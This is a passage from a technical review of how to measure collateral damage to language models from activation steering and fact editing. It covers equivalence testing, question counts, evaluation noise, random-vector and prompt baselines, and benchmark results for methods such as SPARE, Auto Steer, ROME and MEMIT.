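This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact test for losses only, which gives 0.054. Both values are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so many papers would report "no significant difference".

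That result depends heavily on the number of questions in the test. With 100 questions, 8 losses and 6 gains, McNemar's *p*-value would be 0.59. With 10,000 questions, 800 losses and 600 gains, it would be below 0.000001. As percentages, the net change and churn are the same in all three cases. If "not significant" counted as "unharmed", a developer could make an intervention look safer by testing it on fewer questions. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small or too noisy to detect one.

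To show that any change is small, an evaluator can use the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. Before testing, the evaluator sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest acceptable change in accuracy. With a margin of 2 points, one test has the null hypothesis that the true change is a loss of 2 points or more, and the other that it is a gain of 2 points or more. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, the two models can be called equivalent within 2 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

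For paired results, the standard error of the net change is

SE = √( (churn − net change²)/*N* ) = √( (0.14 − 0.02²)/1,000 ) = 1.18 points

The 90% interval is −2.0 ± 1.645 × 1.18, or about −3.9 to −0.1. It extends well below −2, so the evaluator hasn't shown equivalence. The evaluator also hasn't shown harm by the usual standard, since the 95% interval runs from −4.3 to +0.3 and includes zero. The test was too small to establish either equivalence or harm.

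That is one of four possible outcomes Lakens describes. The table illustrates them with invented results, all with 14% churn and a 2-point margin.

| Questions | Net change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | −3.9 to −0.1 | Inconclusive |
| 14,000 | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 | Equivalent, with no difference detected |
| 14,000 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | A real loss, but within the margin |
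| 14,000 | −3.0 | −3.5 to −2.5 | A real loss, larger than the margin |

Statistics can't determine the margin. Tomek and colleagues advise basing it on the consequences of acting on the result. On MMLU, a 2-point margin means accepting up to 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, which may be fine for a chatbot but too many for a medical tool. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This is a poor rule for checking for collateral damage, because a developer who ran fewer questions would get a wider margin. Developers rarely state a margin. Singh found none in 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original.

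### How many questions the test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions:

*n* = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √churn ÷ margin )²

The 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%. Singh includes the 0.842 to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero. Median churn on MMLU was 14%, so a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions.

Singh's figure of 2,164 questions is too low for a test of equivalence in both directions. The test can fail because the sample shows too large a loss or too large a gain, and Lakens's formula allows for this by using 1.282 in place of 0.842. With 2,164 questions, the chance of success is only about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000. Singh's figure is correct for ruling out only a loss, which may be all that a check for collateral damage needs.

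| Benchmark | Median churn in compressed models | Questions to rule out a 2-point loss | Questions to rule out a 2-point change either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |

GPQA is a harder exam than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because its churn was lower. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, so ruling out a 1-point loss on MMLU takes 8,656 questions. A true change other than zero also increases the number. If the intervention lowers the MMLU score by 1 point, showing that the loss is below 2 points also takes 8,656 questions. These churn figures come from compression, and a strong steering vector could cause more churn, so the evaluator should measure it in a pilot run and use that figure in the formula.

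Many checks in the steering literature use too few questions to show equivalence within 2 points. At 14% churn, a test with fewer than about 950 questions can't do so even if the observed net change is exactly zero, because the interval is too wide. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* uses five questions per MMLU subject, or 285 in total. RACE's middle-school test has 1,436 questions, which is just enough, but if its churn were also 14%, it would pass only if the observed change were within about 0.4 points of zero.

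Pairing the answers reduces the number of questions needed. Treating the two runs as separate samples would raise Singh's requirement for MMLU from 2,164 questions to 7,727. Ignoring the pairing can also make real damage look like noise. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports a 2.3-point drop on MMLU, which is about one standard error if the runs are treated as separate samples. With pairing, the drop is about two standard errors if churn was 14%, which would be fairly good evidence of harm. Churn can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, so a reader needs the answers to individual questions.

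An evaluator with many variants to screen can save effort by dropping questions that almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with a little randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept more than 85% of the flips that compression caused. The shortened test is less suitable for a final check, since a strong intervention might break answers that stayed the same across the ten runs.

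### Noise from sampling, prompts and answer extraction

When a model generates its answers with some randomness, two runs will differ even if nothing else has changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from which questions were tested. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only more questions can reduce data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models if it is at least about 11 points, and a paired test can detect one of about 8 points. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in Wang's paired comparisons, so repeated runs are often worthwhile.

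Changing the prompt format can affect results as much as an intervention does. Singh tested an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 MMLU questions with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Removing the template raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.0% and flipped 21% of the results, compared with about 20% on average when the same model was compressed.

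The order of the options can also change a model's answers, and accuracy is a poor guide to how much. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), one change of prompt format made a model's MMLU answers much less dependent on option order, with no detectable change in accuracy. With another model and format, accuracy fell sharply while sensitivity to order stayed about the same. Testing each question with its options in several orders can therefore reveal a side effect that a single order would miss.

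Answer extraction can have even larger effects. In one of Singh's tests, changing the filter that finds the final number in a GSM8K reply raised accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs, because the strict filter had rejected answers such as "$18" for their dollar sign. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of GSM8K replies with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. The limit on reply length also affects scores. The model in Verma's tests scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its replies, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

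Using the same software before and after does not remove this problem, because a model that gives longer replies after steering may exceed the length limit or phrase its answers in a way the filter can't parse. The rate of parsing failures already varies widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rates on MMLU from 0.1% for one 7-billion-parameter model to 94.1% for one 1.7-billion-parameter model. An evaluator should report how many replies were cut off and how many could not be parsed, before and after the intervention. If either number rises, the evaluator should mark the saved replies again more leniently, as Goyal and Daumé did with Gemma's.

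### Testing many benchmarks at once

Each additional benchmark increases the chance of a false alarm. If an intervention has no effect and the evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing MMLU's 57 subjects separately would produce about three false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025. Holm's method controls false alarms equally well and misses fewer real effects. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold.

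Kübler and colleagues instead combine the benchmarks into one decision, and offer three ways of doing so:

- The *pooled test* adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test. It is best at detecting slight damage spread across many abilities.
- The *max drop test* takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of loss and uses simulation to find how often chance alone would produce one as strong. It is best when the damage affects one ability.
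- *Fisher's method* combines the *p*-values of the separate tests and falls between the other two.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test found nothing unusual (*p* = 0.21), but the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave a *p*-value of about 0.01. An evaluator who fears damage to one particular ability should therefore not rely on pooling, and should not run all three tests and report only the most favourable result. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests finds a loss, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as three times the chosen level.

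To support a claim of equivalence on every benchmark, an intervention must pass each test separately. Adding benchmarks therefore makes a false claim less likely, and the thresholds need no correction for the number of tests. However, a harmless intervention may fail a test by chance. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Raising that chance to 80% requires each test to succeed about 98% of the time, which takes roughly twice as many questions per benchmark.

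## Checking a steered model

A developer can turn a steering vector up, down or off. A vector that is harmless at one strength may do serious damage at another, so a check on a steered model has to cover a range of strengths. Before starting, the developer has to decide where in the model the vector acts and which test questions to count. The developer then has to compare the results with those from a random vector of the same size and from a prompt that asks for the behaviour the vector is meant to produce.

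### Fixing the layers, tokens and questions

A vector can act on one layer or several, and on every token or only a few. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* shows how much this choice matters in its tests of SPARE, a method that steers a model to rely on a supplied text over what it learned in training. SPARE adjusts many *features* at once, sometimes more than 50 in a single layer. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to correspond to one concept or pattern. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent.

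| Model | Unsteered | SPARE on the last prompt token | SPARE on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 |

The scores in the last column fell because the models had started to produce fragments of web addresses, which can't be seen from the scores alone. Their knowledge was still in the weights, which steering doesn't change, and the same method left the scores almost unchanged when it acted on a single token. When a score drops to about the level of guessing, the evaluator should read some of the model's output before deciding what went wrong.

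The test code that the study borrowed steers every token by default, so the researchers had to change that setting to match their own method. A developer who overlooks such a default will test a different intervention from the one users get. A stable MMLU score also doesn't prove that steering a single token is safe. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, applying SPARE to the last prompt token lowered Gemma's accuracy from 62.6% to 53.0%.

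The effect of steering depends on the layer as well. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* also steers models towards or away from trusting a supplied text. In one version of Llama 3.2 3B, subtracting the steering vector at layer 15 reduced this trust by 19.6 points more than a random vector did, but at layer 21 the difference was only 1.8 points.

Steering strengths don't transfer between models either, because activations differ in size. Their average length was about 104 in a Qwen model and 27 in the Llama model. A vector of length 50 is about half as long as a typical activation in Qwen and nearly twice as long as one in Llama. Vectors of that length severely damaged Llama's text. Developers should report strength as a fraction of the average activation length, along with the raw number.

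The score also has to cover the same questions with and without steering. In the same study, the researchers at first counted only replies that gave either the text's answer or the remembered one. Steering produced more replies that gave neither, so more questions were left out of the calculation. When they counted every question, one estimated effect changed from −4.0 to −16.2 points.

Yang and colleagues test every method and strength on the same 20 MMLU questions for a given concept, for a total of 10,000 questions over 500 concepts. The total is enough to compare methods on average, but 20 questions are too few to measure the effect of any one vector precisely. If 14% of answers flip, the standard error for a single concept is more than 8 points.

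### Sweeping the strength

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early large sweep. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. At each setting they measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Both scores stayed roughly level between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. This pattern held for all 29 features on MMLU and for most on PubMedQA.

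*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives examples of what the model wrote when asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" as the researchers turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias. At strength 0, the model gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote a rambling passage about men in elementary school teaching.

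The range from −5 to 5 is specific to those features in that model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages differences between prompt pairs, lowered MMLU scores by a couple of points even at strengths of 1 and −1. Anthropic's researchers could also have missed small losses within their range, because they estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and the results fluctuated even at strengths near zero.

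A sweep also shows where extra strength stops helping. The table gives results from the context-grounding study for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The target is the share of 137 questions on which the model follows a supplied text that contradicts its memory. The last column gives accuracy without a supplied text.

| Strength | Follows the text | KL divergence from the unsteered model | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
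| 0 | 46.7% | 0 | 31.6% |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 31–32% |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 29.8% |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 28.2% |

Raising the strength from 20 to 30 changed the result on only about two more questions, while the KL divergence more than doubled. At 40 the target effect shrank. The researchers had set a limit of 0.1 on KL divergence, so 20 was the highest tested strength that passed.

At that strength, the measured damage was small. MMLU accuracy fell by the 2.3 points discussed earlier, which may be a real loss. Accuracy on 1,000 questions from ARC, a school science test, fell from 75.4% to 75.2%. Steering improved the result on 10.2% of the target questions and worsened none.

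The clearest way to present a sweep is a graph of benchmark loss against target effect, with a point for each strength. Readers can then compare two methods at the same target effect. Comparing them at the same strength would mean little, since each method has its own scale. The developer should choose the final strength using one set of questions and report results on another, because the best score among ten settings is partly due to luck. Raj fixed the strengths in this way before measuring the steering effect on held-out questions.

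### Adding a random vector of the same size

Adding any large enough vector will disturb a model. To find out how much of an effect comes from the steering vector's direction, the evaluator draws a random vector, scales it to the same length and applies it at the same layers and tokens. The evaluator then needs to run both the target test and the collateral check with the random vector.

Random vectors usually have very little effect on the target behaviour. Raj measured an average steering effect of 0.124 for Contrastive Activation Addition and close to zero for random vectors of the same length. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a study of 67 behaviours, random directions changed the judged scores by about 0.007.

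The comparison with a random vector can give a different result on tests of the model's other abilities. In the context-grounding study, a random vector of equal length changed the MMLU and ARC scores about as much as the steering vector did. If the small MMLU loss was real, it probably came from adding any vector of that length and had little to do with the direction chosen. The model would still be worse for users, but the developer would know to try steering at a lower strength or on fewer tokens before spending time on a better vector.

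Vectors of equal length don't always disturb a model equally. At strength 20, the random vector in that study produced a KL divergence of 0.041, about half the steering vector's 0.076. Raj therefore added a stricter control, rescaling random vectors until they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The rescaling worked in 94.7% of attempts. Another control shuffled the labels on the training examples before computing the vector, so the same examples no longer contrasted the behaviour with its opposite. The steering effect was much larger than either control's.

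A single random vector isn't enough, because some do more damage than others. Raj drew 20 for each comparison and still treated the extremes of their results as descriptive, not as a formal significance test.

### Comparing with a prompt

Steering's side effects are justified only if it has some advantage over asking the model to behave differently, which is much simpler. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny". The tool writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and works out how far to turn each feature up or down.

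Sprejer and colleagues tried 14 such requests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 171 in all, and told the models to reason in writing before answering. Each model answered every question under four conditions: unsteered, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply out of 5 for how well it showed the requested behaviour and for how coherent it was.

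| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

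In the paper's headline comparison, accuracy fell from 66% with prompting to 46% with Auto Steer on the small model, and from 87% to 73% on the large one. Compared with the unsteered models, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 and 12.1 points, which is still severe.

The damage depended on the requested style. Steering the 8B model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at about 61%, but accuracy fell to 33% for emotional, 32% for humorous and 25% for educational. Each figure comes from 171 questions and is uncertain by about 7 points either way, but the gap between the two groups is far larger. The models already sounded formal and analytical when answering exam questions, so styles close to that required little change.

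Some of the drop in accuracy may come from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent replies often lacked one. The least coherent replies were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. A second, more lenient marking would have shown how much of the drop came from missing tags, though a user would have received a bad reply either way.

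Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. That conclusion needs some caution, because prompting barely changed the behaviour, and a method that does almost nothing will rarely damage accuracy. Prompting added 0.20 to the small model's behaviour score and 0.02 to the large one's, while Auto Steer added 0.56 and 0.48. A fairer test would weaken the steering, or strengthen the prompt, until both changed the target behaviour equally. Sprejer and colleagues couldn't do this because they tested only the vendor's recommended steering strength, and they say that a lower strength might have done less harm.

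Steering and prompting had similar target effects in the context-grounding study. The model followed the supplied text on 56.9% of questions with steering and 55.5% with a suitable prompt, so steering offered little advantage.

Prompts also have side effects. Durmus gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that expressed views on abortion, then asked it multiple-choice questions about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% depending on the prompt. The prompted model should therefore get the same check for side effects as the steered one.

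### Side effects that accuracy scores miss

Even within the range where MMLU scores stayed level, Anthropic's features had unintended effects. Turning the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while one that responds to talk of immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9. Developers name a feature after the texts that activate it, but these results show that the name can be a poor guide to the effects of turning the feature up.

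Steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives had a helpful side effect. It lowered bias scores across nine categories, including age and disability, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Anthropic tested only 29 features out of millions, so these results don't show how common harmful or helpful side effects are.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for them more widely. They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested the results on 17 datasets covering bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and harmful requests. They summarised the unintended changes as

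Entanglement = √( (1/*n*) Σ (steered score − original score)² )

where the sum covers the *n* datasets outside the target. Squaring the differences stops a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another. It also means that the measure counts improvements as well as damage.

Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgement. The highest entanglement was above 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% for the other two models. As in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, a developer who tested only general abilities would have missed the largest changes.

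Each combination of model and steering method needs its own check, because steering toward the same target can have opposite side effects. Steering against *intrinsic hallucination*, in which a model contradicts the text it has been given, made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to invent fewer unsupported facts, one method also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while another increased them.

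Even a score for the targeted behavior can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

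A bias score can improve even when a model gives as many stereotyped answers as before. Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 counter-stereotyped ones and 20 unrelated ones, and steering then turns 15 of the unrelated answers into counter-stereotyped ones. If the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers among those that take either side, it improves from 50/80 (63%) to 50/95 (53%). Reporting all three counts would show that the number of stereotyped answers hasn't changed.

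### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to steer only when the input calls for it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each steered layer. The gate is a small classifier, trained on 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences, that estimates how much a token's activation resembles those from toxic text. The new activation is

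*x*′ = (1 − *g*)*x* + *g* *T*(*x*)

where *T*(*x*) is the fully steered activation and *g* lies between 0 and 1. When *g* is close to 0, the model runs almost as if nobody had steered it.

In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas. Under ordinary steering, a story that began with an old man in a forest turned into computer code, but with the gate it continued as a story.

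For the main test, they set each method to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows toxicity and MMLU accuracy in percent, with Contrastive Activation Addition as the steering method.

| Model | Unsteered: toxicity / MMLU | Steered: toxicity / MMLU | Steered with gate: toxicity / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
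| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 / 60.8 | 13.7 / 60.0 | 8.6 / 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 / 53.1 | 4.5 / 51.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 / 74.2 | 14.2 / 73.1 | 9.8 / 73.0 |

The gate removed more toxicity for roughly the same MMLU loss, about one point. It needs one extra set of example sentences and very little computation. If the classifier can't distinguish toxic text from ordinary text, the gate stays about half open everywhere and the method behaves much like ordinary steering.

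Conditional steering can damage a model's other abilities if it steers at the wrong time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method changed them too, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. Another method in the same study stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually reduced unintended changes compared with steering every input, but did badly when the target was bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold.

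Conditional steering also makes a check for collateral damage easier to pass. If the gate stays shut on every MMLU question, the benchmark tests only the original model, and an unchanged score doesn't show whether the model's abilities suffer when the gate opens. The evaluator should record how often the gate opens on each benchmark and add tests that open it, such as a mathematics problem inside an abusive message.

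Other remedies change how the vector acts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the idea that some directions in the activations matter more than others. They define the damage from moving an activation *h* to a new position *x* as

damage = (*x* − *h*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *h*)

The matrix Σ comes from activations on ordinary text and gives more weight to directions along which they are usually large. If activations are typically twice as large along one direction as along another, the same shift along the first counts as four times as much damage. The COAST method moves the activation as close to the steering direction as the developer specifies, keeps its length the same, and looks for the position that does the least damage.

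COAST slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4%. At the same success on the target, its accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition. But a simpler method that rotates the activation without changing its length did about as well. Averaged over six tests of 100 questions each, the two methods' accuracies differed by no more than 0.33 points on any of four models, and each was ahead on two. Most of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed. However, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, at high strengths, letting the length grow a little can make the text much more fluent with almost no change in the steering effect.

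Nguyen and colleagues also propose their formula for predicting lost accuracy, since the correlation between the two was stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparison used two steering methods at many strengths. Both damage and lost accuracy tend to grow with strength, so even a crude measure such as the distance moved might have correlated well. A better test would compare different vectors with the same target effect.

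Steering with fewer features can also help. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* replaced SPARE's large set with 8 to 15 features that had the strongest influence. With steering on every token, Llama 3 8B scored 63.3% on MMLU, compared with 24.2% under SPARE, and followed supplied texts more often. Finding the features took about four hours on one graphics processor for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the study.

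The easiest safeguard is to reject steering vectors that disturb ordinary replies. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any candidate that changed the model's output probabilities too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, unintended changes often more than doubled. The filter somewhat reduced the target effect, and it can only catch changes that appear on the prompts used to run it.

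## Checking a model after facts are edited

Unlike a steering vector, an edit stays in the weights, so each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. A check on an edited model therefore has to test a range of abilities after different numbers of edits.

### How ROME writes one fact into a matrix

The matrix that ROME changes sits in a middle layer, in the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME stores a new value *v* under the tower's key *k*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives the details in three steps:

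1. **Find the key.** The program averages the key over 50 short random texts placed in front of "Eiffel Tower", so that it works in many contexts.
2. **Find the value.** The search for a *v* that produces "Rome" includes a penalty. It keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so the model still treats the subject as a tower.
3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** The new matrix is

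*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The matrix *C* records which directions keys usually take in ordinary text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample behind it as 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edit succeeds. For any other key *q*, the output shifts by

*s* × (*v* − *Wk*), where *s* = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

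If *q* has no overlap with *k* in this sense, *s* is 0 and the output doesn't change. If *s* is 0.1, the output moves by a tenth of the shift meant for the Eiffel Tower. Including *C* keeps these disturbances as small as possible on average over the sampled text, but it can't make them all zero. Every token has a key, including ordinary words in a reading passage or a mathematics problem, so an edit to one fact can disturb abilities unrelated to facts.

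### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests:

- *Reliability*: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- *Generalization*: it also gives the new answer when the question is worded differently, such as "In which city would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?"
- *Locality*: it still gives its old answers about other facts, such as the location of the Louvre.

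Locality is a narrow form of specificity, and its measured value depends heavily on which facts are tested. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact barely changed accuracy on unrelated facts from a dataset called ZsRE (24.2% before, 23.2% after). The paper also introduced CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, which tests whether an edit affects closely related subjects. On those subjects, fine-tuning reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the true answer from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME reduced it only to 75.4%.

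Even a good locality test can miss a loss of reading ability, because it asks for only a few words after a short prompt. Suppose an edit lowers the model's probability of "Paris" for the Louvre from 90% to 60%. Paris is still the most likely answer, so the model passes. A RACE passage has hundreds of tokens, all of which go through the edited matrix, and the model has to combine information from several sentences. Small disturbances that don't change the answer about the Louvre could still make the model get a question about the passage wrong, such as why a baker gave away his bread.

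Locality scores also need to be compared with the unedited model's score. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that an unedited 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 14% to 15% on CounterFact's locality test, because the model had to rank the correct answer first and often hadn't learned it. So an edited version of that model could score 14% without having lost any of the knowledge tested.

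### The first broad tests of edited models

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited versions of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B on eight kinds of task: arithmetic reasoning, inference between sentences, two forms of question answering, dialogue, summarization, finding names in text, and judging sentiment. Both question-answering tests supplied a passage to read. Besides ROME, the researchers used three editing methods:

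- KN (Knowledge Neurons) finds individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights.
- MEND trains a second network to convert a fine-tuning step into a small change in the weights.
- MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can insert many facts at once.

A single KN edit reduced scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero, although it changed less than 1% of the model's weights. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits were made one after another, up to 20 on GPT-2 XL and 10 on LLaMA-1. MEND and MEMIT can insert a batch of facts in one operation, and larger batches usually did more damage. Applying several batches in sequence also lowered scores.

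Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive changes in the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. After five edits the share was 49%, and after 15 it was 73%. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. RECT preserved more than 94% of the edits' reliability and generalization and reduced the damage on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

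### How many edits each method survived

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 1,000 edits, applied one at a time. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy in percent. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, CSQA tests common sense, and PMET is a refinement of MEMIT.

| Method and number of edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
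| Unedited | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| KN, 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT, 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET, 1,000 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| MEND, 1,000 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 58.6 |

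A model edited with GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, lost about three MMLU points after 10 edits and scored zero on every test after 100. The number of edits a method could make without serious damage also depended heavily on the model. PMET left Llama 2's scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, but Mistral 7B scored zero on all four tests after 20. When Li and colleagues continued to 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the models produced only blank replies or random characters.

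MMLU scores could fall to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the software searched the generated text for an answer instead of comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

After 100 ROME edits, Mistral 7B scored zero on the four tests in the table but seemed to improve on one safety test, where its accuracy at recognising hateful statements rose from 42.5% to 56.7%. The scores 43.3% and 56.7% recur throughout the results for badly damaged models. They add up to 100%, as they would if a broken model gave the same answer to every statement and its score depended only on which answer it gave.

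The results of Li and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that larger models suffer less from editing. They applied ROME to Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After ten edits, the largest model's MMLU accuracy had fallen from 26.2% to 2.6%, while the 1-billion-parameter model still scored 25.5%. However, all the models had started close to guessing, and both the largest model and the 1-billion-parameter model had lost nearly all their ability on BBH. MEMIT did little measurable harm at any size within 100 edits, but its results for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

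The evidence that instruction tuning helps is also mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, GSM8K accuracy fell by 32% of its original value in the base version of Llama 2 and by 9% in the chat version. With Mistral, the instruction-tuned version did worse, scoring zero on MMLU while the base version still scored 24.6%.

### Whether one benchmark can measure the damage

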